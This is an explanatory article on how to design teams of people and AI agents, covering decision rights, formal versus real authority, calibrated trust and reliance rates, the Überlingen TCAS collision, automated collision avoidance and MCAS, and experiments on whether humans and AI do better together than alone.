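# Designing teams of people and AI agents: roles, trust and who decides when they disagree

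## Roles, decision rights and calibrated trust

In a human–AI team, people and AI agents share a piece of work. An AI agent is software that carries out a task of several steps and can act on other systems, for example by sending a payment or changing a file, whereas a decision aid only recommends such actions. Companies, hospitals and public bodies now give agents work that their staff used to do. Whoever sets up the team has to settle who does what, how far people and agents should rely on each other, and whose decision stands when they disagree. Engineers had already studied these problems in cockpits and chemical plants, and economists had studied them in the dealings between managers and subordinates. Most of the vocabulary comes from those two fields.

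A refund request can illustrate the basic terms. A customer tells an online shop that the $80 headphones that arrived five weeks ago have stopped working. The shop's AI agent reads the message, looks up the order and checks it against the shop's rules. It can then approve and send the refund, refuse it, or refer the case to an employee.

The agent's role consists of the tasks it performs, the information it receives for them and the results it answers for. A shop cannot reprimand an agent, so in practice some person or department answers for what the agent pays out. A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision or to overrule whoever made it. Shops can divide these rights finely. One might let the agent grant refunds up to $50 but never refuse one, reasoning that a wrong payment costs little and a wrong refusal loses a customer. The headphones cost more than $50, so the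 agent passes the case to an employee. This is called escalation, as it is when an employee passes a case to her manager. Suppose the agent recommends refusing the refund because the shop accepts returns for only thirty days. The employee sees that the headphones are broken rather than unwanted, and grants the refund. This is an override, because her decision replaces the agent's recommendation.

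### Dividing the work between people and machines

The best-known early answer to who does what comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts for the US National Research Council. In one chapter, Fitts and his colleagues listed people as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact from a large memory, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. They listed machines as better at working quickly, applying force, doing repetitive work, calculating and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. On the refund desk, the agent would look up orders and add up sums, and a person would judge whether the customer's story is true.

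The list is partly out of date. In 1951 it assigned recognising patterns and retrieving facts from large stores to people, but software now does both very well. Another criticism would remain even if the list were updated. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reported that several writers already found the list insufficient because it leaves out how the person and the computer work together and how the person keeps up the skill and motivation the job needs.

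Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single choice between person and machine with a choice at each of four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. At each stage, a designer sets a level of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. A shop handling refund claims might fully automate the gathering (the agent fetches the order and the customer's earlier refunds), automate most of the analysis (it estimates how likely the claim is to be genuine), leave the choice to an employee, and automate the payment once the employee approves it. The refund desk as a whole then has no single level of automation. They also insist that automation changes what people do rather than merely taking work off them. An employee who used to open the order history herself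 and now reads a summary has a different job, even if she makes the same decision.

When a decision is being made, small differences in the level of automation have large effects. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, summarises a five-level scale that the researchers Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. At the first level, the person decides and acts without help. At the second, the software makes suggestions and the person still decides. At the third, the software decides and acts, but only with the person's consent. At the fourth, it decides and acts by itself, and the person can only veto. At the fifth, the person does nothing. The difference between consent and veto matters when the person is too busy to respond, because the software then goes ahead unless it needs consent.

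### Formal and real authority

An employee who must approve every refund above $50 holds the decision right, but she may not control the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they attribute the gap between them to information.

In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a project to carry out, and each of them may or may not find out what the candidate projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves his proposal. She has a good reason to: a project that she picked blindly could turn out much worse, and his favourite is on average worth something to her too. Write *E* for the probability that the superior is informed and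 *e* for the probability that the subordinate is. The subordinate then has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. So a supervisor who has time to look properly into one refund in ten, and who receives a recommendation on every one, has formal authority over all the refunds and real authority over a tenth of them. (Much of the paper concerns how hard each side then works to become informed.)

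A superior with too many matters under her formal authority has little time to learn about any of them, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that she endorses many proposals she would have rejected if she had looked into them. Urgency has a similar effect. When she can start to investigate only after the proposal arrives, and every day of delay costs money, she looks briefly and signs. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside member of a thesis jury who waits for the finished document and then has little choice but to accept it. A manager who signs what an AI agent prepares is likely to face both overload and urgency, since the agent can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them.

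The conflict of interest in Aghion and Tirole's model arises because the subordinate is a person with a career to advance and perks to enjoy. An AI agent has neither, but their argument about information still applies. It requires only a reviewer who knows less than whoever or whatever prepared the proposal, and a proposal that may differ from the one she would have chosen. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, arguing that a system that sets out the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off.

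A company that buys access to a model can change its instructions and the workflow around it, but it cannot change how the vendor trained the model to fit the vendor's own values. Park tested whether a change in circumstances could reverse four models' recommendations on 20 business decisions, each with two options. One model was openly published, so Park could compare versions from before and after that training, and the trained version was much less able to reverse its recommendation. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so, but the evidence that training caused this is indirect because their vendors don't release the earlier versions. If this holds outside constructed scenarios, the vendor may have some of the real authority over a shop's refund desk.

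Formal authority is still useful to an uninformed manager. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which one of the projects would lose the manager money and she can verify the subordinate's evidence. She can then refuse to sign until his evidence rules that project out. Similarly, a refund supervisor could reject any request that comes without the order record and the customer's own message.

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrides as one measure of real authority. They warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal stops making the proposal, which is a problem for any similar statistic. A low count may therefore mean that the superior approves everything or that the subordinate proposes only what the superior already likes. An AI agent tuned on the superior's past approvals would also produce a low count.

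### Trust, reliance and two rates

An employee cannot check everything, so she has to judge when to go along with the agent, and much of the research on that judgement concerns trust. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of that research, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that another person or a machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the time available. An employee with two hundred cases in her queue may accept recommendations she does not trust. Another may check every case because her manager told her to, even though she trusts the agent completely.

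Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

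A single level of trust for a whole system is usually a mistake, even if the level is right on average. Lee and See call the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions "specificity". The shop's agent may be nearly perfect at finding orders but poor at telling whether a customer's headphones are broken or just unwanted. An employee with well-calibrated trust would accept the order details without checking them and read the customer's complaint herself. She can do this only if someone has identified the agent's weaknesses and she knows what they are.

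Reliance can be counted from the right records, although trust can't be observed directly. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) notes that the rules are written in terms of verification and reliance, and hardly of trust, because law regulates conduct. Williams takes the definition of appropriate reliance from the research literature: accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. It is measured by how often a person accepts correct output and how often they accept wrong output. (For the second rate, Williams instead uses the share of wrong output that the person catches.) A low rate of accepting correct output is under-reliance, and a high rate of accepting wrong output is over-reliance.

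Both rates are necessary because the overall acceptance rate does not show how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and two employees each accept 900 of them. The first accepts 810 right ones and 90 wrong ones. That is 90 per cent of each kind, so her reviews do not separate right from wrong at all. The second accepts 860 right ones and 40 wrong ones, or about 96 per cent and 40 per cent. A dashboard that reported only overall acceptance would show 90 per cent for both. It takes a further calculation to tell whether either employee and the agent do better together than each would alone, which researchers call complementarity.

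The rates are easy to define but often hard to measure, because someone must know which outputs were wrong. A customer whom the shop wrongly refuses may buy elsewhere, leaving no record of the error. Williams finds that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail but not how readily lawyers notice the failures. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the text shows that a precedent is missing, and Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo the work. The employee who reads the agent's summary of a complaint has the same problem when the summary omits an important sentence.

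### Four questions about a disagreement

An arbitration protocol is the rule that settles whose decision stands. Few teams would use the term, and the rule is often unwritten, but any working arrangement determines who acts first, who can overrule, what triggers a handover, and what happens when no answer comes.

Letting an agent act before review gives it more power than it may seem to. If the agent sends the $80 at once and an employee reviews the payment the next morning, she can still disagree, but now she has to ask a customer for money back. Aghion and Tirole call this type of arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior reverses the decision only when she would gain more from the change than she would lose by undoing what was done. The employee will therefore leave smaller mistakes uncorrected even after she notices them. If nobody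 can undo the action, the right to overrule it afterwards is useless.

A team can give either the person or the machine the right to overrule the other, though people tend to assume that the person holds it. For example, a shop could set its payment system to block any refund that an employee approves for an account with a record of fraud. The employee then needs a way to appeal, because otherwise the block is final.

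Every trigger for handing a case from the agent to a person misses some cases. A money limit is simple to apply, but a $50 limit lets through a fraudulent claim for $49. A trigger based on the agent's confidence estimate catches the hard cases only if the estimate is lower when the agent is more often wrong. Customers can ask for a person if they know that one is available. An employee who monitors the agent can step in when something looks odd, but may miss it if their attention has lapsed.

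Sometimes nobody picks up a referral. Suppose the agent passes on the headphones case on Friday evening, after the employee has gone home. If the shop requires her consent, the customer waits until Monday. If she has only a veto, the agent's decision takes effect once the time for objecting runs out. She can stop the refund under both rules, but if she doesn't respond over the weekend, the results are opposite. When such cases pile up, their outcomes depend on the shop's default, whether or not anyone thought about it.

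The same four questions apply to each case below, from aircraft collision warnings to AI agents that receive whole jobs, but the answers differ a good deal.

### The person who takes over

Many protocols end with the agent passing cases it cannot handle to a person. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about process plants and took some examples from flight decks, explained why that person may not be ready. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and they include the rare emergencies. The operator must handle these without the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

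Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand also kept a mental picture of its current state, and Bainbridge notes that some arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form this picture. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have it. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work, even though their own skill has faded.

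Having the operator watch the machine does not solve this problem. Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help, since people copy figures down without taking them in. Supervision is also difficult if the plant installed the computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can. The operator then cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

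Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that relies on other people's studies, and part of it applies only to industrial plants, since a refund clerk has no fine manual control of valves to lose. Her point about knowledge applies more easily to refund work. Once an agent settles the simple claims, staff are left with disputes, suspected fraud and furious customers. New employees never handle the thousands of ordinary claims that taught their older colleagues to recognise an unusual one. Bainbridge reported the same concern about automated plants, where the people monitoring the system had once run the plant by hand, and the next generation of operators would not have the skills the automation relied on.

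The remedies she proposed cost money. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A process that is simple and cheap to shut down should do so automatically. She argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training. A shop that followed this advice would deliberately send some simple refunds to staff to keep them in practice, and would lose part of the savings it bought the agent for.

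## Aircraft collision warnings that outrank the controller

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by radioing instructions, which crews must normally follow. Large airliners also carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues commands to climb or descend when a collision is close. If the controller and TCAS disagree, the crew must now follow TCAS, whereas a person on the refund desk can usually overrule the software. The crew's obligation lasts about half a minute at a time. The rules were much less clear in 2002, when 71 people died in a collision over southern Germany after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

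### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account of the collision, explains how TCAS works. The system needs no ground equipment. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it calculates their distance from the time the reply takes. It uses these replies to project both flight paths to the point where the aircraft will be closest, and it recalculates the time left to that point every second.

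At cruising altitude, a first alert ("traffic, traffic") sounds about 48 seconds before that point. The crew should look out and be ready, but not manoeuvre. About 35 seconds before the same point, the system issues an order such as "climb, climb", officially called a "resolution advisory". The pilot then has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start climbing, and should reach 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS orders concern only vertical movement, never turns.

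If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their orders so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Neither crew sees the other's order, and neither needs to as long as both obey. But if one crew does the opposite of its order while the other obeys, both aircraft will climb or both will descend.

### The last minute over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at a right angle near Überlingen on Lake Constance.

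Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace, but only one was working because his colleague had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, which disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also switched off the main telephone lines. He was moving between two screens to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen airport, and he lost time trying to phone the airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alarm about the two aircraft 128 seconds before the collision and tried to call him eleven times, but couldn't get through.

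Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. Their captain, an instructor, ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, as the pilot flying the Tupolev pushed the nose down, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend.

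A copilot with no duties on that flight was sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots. He pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. At 29 seconds the controller, who had received no reply, repeated his instruction, which cut the discussion short. He then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

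At 22 seconds before the collision, TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend faster, and its captain complied. At 13 seconds, the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich, but the controller had turned back to the Airbus and did not hear them. At 8 seconds, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again called out the order. The Tupolev was still descending when the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on board both.

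Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well below it, so even the controller's late instruction could have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the TCAS orders would also have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them.

The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. When the TCAS order to climb came, they had already agreed to descend and had started descending. They had studied TCAS in the classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator. The investigators suggest that the captain may not have known that TCAS would normally give the other aircraft the opposite order. They found it understandable that he thought his decision was correct.

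Nobody else had better information than TCAS. The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and first clearly showed the Boeing's descent 8 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but at night, with the aircraft closing at about 365 metres per second, they could not judge its altitude. The BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but points out that in this situation he has no better basis for it than TCAS.

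### What the rules said about conflicting orders

In 2002, pilots could find official support for following either TCAS or the controller when the two disagreed. Procedures published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, let pilots exercise their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. ICAO also warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS order, but it put the warning in an annex that mainly contains technical specifications.

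The Tupolev's flight manual was also inconsistent. One passage treated the controller's instructions and keeping a lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. A table presented the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. But another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS order. The captain's descent was consistent with the first passage but violated this prohibition. The BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

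Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had advised pilots in 1998 to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, but the guidance had no legal force for either airline. In Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an American pilot writes that crews who started using TCAS in the United States had always put it above the controller. Two crews could therefore meet in the same airspace with different ideas about whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

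Once a pilot reported that he was responding to a TCAS order, the controller had to stop changing that aircraft's flight path. TCAS did not send its orders to the ground automatically, so this rule worked only if the pilot reported in time. The Boeing's crew reported 23 seconds after receiving their order, because the captain was alone at first and the controller was using the frequency to talk to the Tupolev. The Tupolev's crew never mentioned their order to climb, so the controller did not know that TCAS had contradicted him.

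The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan on 31 January 2001. A controller mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people on board.

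### A fixed ranking, and software that can change its mind

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS order even if a controller gave a contrary instruction before, during or after it. ICAO has since adopted that rule. According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, a crew must now follow the order unless doing so would expose the aircraft to a greater danger, such as hitting terrain or stalling. Once TCAS announces "clear of conflict", the crew returns to the controller's instructions. TCAS therefore overrides the controller only for the short time when the controller's information is likely to be out of date.

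The ranking settles who can overrule whom, which is one of the four questions about a disagreement. It does not help a crew when the other aircraft's crew disobeys TCAS. The TCAS version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its orders, but only under strict conditions, which its designers had set so that frequent reversals would not undermine pilots' confidence. One condition was that the aircraft due to climb under the new orders already be more than 100 feet above the other. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS strengthened its original orders to both crews instead of reversing them.

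Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the accident. When Eurocontrol reran the encounter with the modification, TCAS reversed its orders. If the Boeing's crew had responded, their aircraft would have climbed while the Tupolev kept descending, and the two would have missed each other. Version 7.1 of the software later introduced improved reversal logic. It can prevent a collision when one crew obeys and the other does not, provided the obedient crew still has time to change direction.

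### How often crews obey

Eurocontrol has used radar recordings to measure what crews do after a TCAS order. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, covers nine million flight hours and classes only 38 per cent of the orders as followed. In 58 per cent of cases, the crew either did not follow the order or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), gives the share flown in the opposite direction as 34 per cent.

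According to FlightGlobal, compliance with simple "climb" and "descend" orders never exceeded 30 per cent. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even with a generous margin, and up to 22 per cent of responses were the opposite of what was ordered. In a later version of Eurocontrol's assessment, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) still conclude that crews often fly the orders incorrectly. They add that some aircraft fly over Europe every day with TCAS out of service or set to give alerts but no orders.

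Eurocontrol counted pilots as non-compliant if they accepted a TCAS order but climbed too slowly, so its results don't show that most crews defy TCAS. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the order, although crews were still flying almost a third of orders incorrectly. Eurocontrol concedes that it cannot tell directly from the study whether safety suffered.

Compliance rates depend heavily on how compliance is measured. In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6 per cent of an order's duration, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. Manoeuvring against an order is harder to excuse, because it recreates the situation at Überlingen. Even the lower figure of 22 per cent suggests that ICAO's ranking does not always decide what pilots do. They still control the aircraft,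 so TCAS often lacks real authority despite its formal authority.

Pritchett and Fleming also tried several remedies. A training programme was effective, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. Automating the response produced more runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for "crossing climb" orders, in which the aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. To help crews fly the orders accurately, Airbus has a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides the pilot's steering. Another Airbus function reduces the number of orders in congested airspace.

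### Taking the controls at the last moment

The US Air Force went further with the F-16 fighter, whose Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft itself instead of relying on the pilot to comply. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

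The system uses GPS to locate the aircraft and compares its predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. The moment that path meets the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that acted early would keep interrupting them. Waiting until the last moment also makes it clearer whether the pilot needs help, since an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. By then, any conscious pilot would want the same manoeuvre, so there is little to disagree about. But a late recovery leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's position.

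The Air Force started retrofitting its F-16s with the system in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. In May 2016 it recovered the aircraft of a pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. In *Automation saves another pilot*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, he recalls starting the turn and then waking up to hear the word "recover". *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported four confirmed saves by that September. The count is small, but a case like this is unusually strong evidence because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft himself.

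Pilots still had to accept a system that could take the controls from them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons and colleagues, 2016) examined test pilots' trust in such a system. That trust depended on few unnecessary interventions, recoveries similar to those the pilots would have flown themselves, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Test pilots know a system far better than most of its users do, so their trust may rest on evidence that ordinary squadron pilots don't have.

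The Air Force therefore also studied pilots in service. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a large survey and a field study at bases including Shaw in South Carolina, Aviano in Italy, and Kunsan and Osan in South Korea. The researchers wanted to know what undermines calibrated trust and whether pilots would accept other kinds of automation. Pilots may fly for years without needing Auto GCAS, so they have to base most of their opinion of it on briefings, training and other pilots' stories.

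### When the sensor is wrong

TCAS and Auto GCAS both make a narrow decision in seconds, using information that the person lacks or cannot process in time, so a fixed ranking makes sense. TCAS also needs one because each crew's safety depends on being able to predict what the other will do. A pilot who thinks of a better manoeuvre may still cause a collision if the other crew is following the standard one. Auto GCAS has an easier task because the ground is stationary and there is no second crew to coordinate with.

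The case for the ranking does not hold if the machine's information is false. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched steeply enough to be at risk of stalling. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS although neither aircraft was close to stalling.

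The pilots could raise the nose with a switch on the control column, but MCAS resumed a few seconds after they released the switch. They could also cut power to the motor MCAS used, if they recognised the problem in time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know what was pushing the nose down. They countered it more than twenty times before they lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

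TCAS can also receive false information, because it relies on the altitude that other aircraft report, and it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. But a crew that sees a mountain ahead can refuse a TCAS instruction to descend, whereas the MAX crews had to counteract software that was already moving the aircraft. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree significantly. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and only as far as the pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column.

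## Experiments on when people trust an AI partner

A crew must obey a TCAS order within seconds. Most people who work with AI have more freedom because the software suggests an answer and they decide whether to accept it. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this arrangement. The most informative ones measure how well people do a task alone, how well the AI does it alone, and how well people do it with the AI's help.

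### Better than people alone, worse than the stronger party

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many tested several set-ups, which gave 370 comparisons in all. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

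To average experiments that score their tasks differently, the review expresses the gap as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The average was −0.23, a small effect by convention. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 2.3 points less than the stronger party alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The combinations did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64.

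A company that only compares its staff's work before and after they get the AI will probably see an improvement, and may never learn that the AI would have done better alone. The company may still have good reasons to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues mention tasks that can't be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

Results varied widely between experiments, and the type of task explained some of the variation. When participants had to choose between fixed options, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release on the review, gives spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples. When participants had to create something, such as text or an image, the combination scored 0.19 higher. That gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although MIT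 Sloan presents it as good news for creative work. There is stronger evidence that the combination worked better for creative tasks than for decisions.

The relative strength of the person and the AI mattered more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One research team showed both patterns in two tasks, using the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. In the first task, recognising fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, and people who saw the AI's prediction reached 69 per cent. In the second, identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and together with the AI they reached 90 per cent.

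Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review is unlikely to notice when the AI has missed one. Their review of experiments could not test this hypothesis directly. If it is right, many of the experiments left the final decision to the wrong party, since people made it in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

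### The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting

A reviewer can make an AI's results worse. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a reviewer accepts each answer or replaces it with her own. She accepts 72 of the right answers and replaces the other 8, and 4 of her replacements are also right. That makes 76 correct answers, before counting the 20 questions the AI got wrong.

The team's score then depends on what she does with the AI's 20 wrong answers. If she rejects 8 of them and corrects 6 of those, the team scores 82 and beats the AI. If she rejects only 4 and corrects 3, the team scores 79, which is worse than the AI alone. Because she has also spoiled 4 right answers, she needs to correct at least 5 wrong ones for the team to beat the AI.

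Another reviewer could accept 84 answers, as she does in the first case, and still do worse than she does in the second, where she accepts 88. So her result in the second case isn't simply due to trusting the AI too much. Suppose the other reviewer rejects 12 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and is as good as she is at answering the questions he takes over. He spoils 6 right answers and corrects 3 wrong ones, for a score of 77.

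| Reviewer | AI answers accepted | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She rejects 8 wrong answers | 84 | 4 | 6 | 82 |
| She rejects 4 wrong answers | 88 | 4 | 3 | 79 |
| He rejects 4 wrong answers and more right ones | 84 | 6 | 3 | 77 |

Two of these reviewers rely on the AI equally often, but their scores differ by five points because one is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The amount of trust is a poor measure of that skill. The same subtraction works for the experiments. With the hotel reviews, people changed four more answers per hundred from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more per hundred than they made wrong.

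### Whether newer AI closes the gap

The systems in the 2024 review are old, and most of them were not generative AI. The losses showed some signs of fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the review found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

A newer review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, does not support this. It looked only at generative AI and used almost entirely different studies, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the stronger party, this time by 0.35.

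The second figure is less certain than the size of the review suggests, because only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. They included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many participants probably used models that are now out of date.

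Better models would not necessarily close the gap, because they raise both the team's score and the score of the AI alone, which the team has to beat. In the 2024 review, the losses occurred where the AI already outperformed people.

Dividing the work may help more. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 review, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, and these showed a gain of 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. This is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. But the result is plausible, because a person with her own part of the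 task has fewer chances to replace the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

### Quiz players who could mute the AI

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found in two quiz tournaments that people can also beat a stronger AI by working with it. The 23 players, all experienced quiz competitors, formed nine teams and chose their AI partners from 16 systems. Entrants in an open competition had built these systems on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The players knew the systems only by nicknames and had to find out during the games which ones were good.

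Each game had two kinds of question. In the first, any player, human or AI, could buzz in while the moderator was still reading. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut all of its players out of the question. The human players could not check the AI's answer in advance, but they could mute it for the rest of the game. In the second kind, the human players agreed on their own answer before they saw the answers of their two AI partners, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They then gave a final answer, and only that one counted.

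The researchers recorded 1,440 final answers of this second kind, and 81.7 per cent of them were right. The players' own first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and an AI partner picked at random was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AI partners to believe would have been right only 77.6 per cent of the time.

This is complementarity with the AI as the stronger party, which is unexpected given the 2024 review, but the set-up favoured it. The question writers aimed for topics on which people and AI would have different strengths. The players were experts, had two AI partners to compare, and could see during the games how well each one did. With practice, their rate of picking the right AI partner when only one was right also rose from 27 to 75 per cent.

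Gor and colleagues report low rates for both kinds of reliance error. When players started with a wrong answer and at least one AI had the right one, they kept their wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time. When they started with the right answer and at least one AI was wrong, the AI misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. These figures are approximate at best, because the paper bases them on 998 and 666 cases. Together these exceed the total of 1,440 decisions, although no decision can belong to both groups.

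The 3.9 per cent figure also overstates how open-minded the players were. In about half of all cases they had no answer or were unsure of it, so they had little to lose by switching. When they were confident of a wrong answer, they missed 16.9 per cent of their opportunities. In the 31 cases where one AI partner agreed with their wrong answer and the other offered the right one, they stuck with the wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

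Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but they rarely timed it well. The researchers later calculated the best moment to mute, and 73 per cent of the muting decisions came after it. Another 18 per cent came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty.

### Losing trust after an error

One tournament question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI player buzzed in immediately and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's human teammates immediately asked to mute it.

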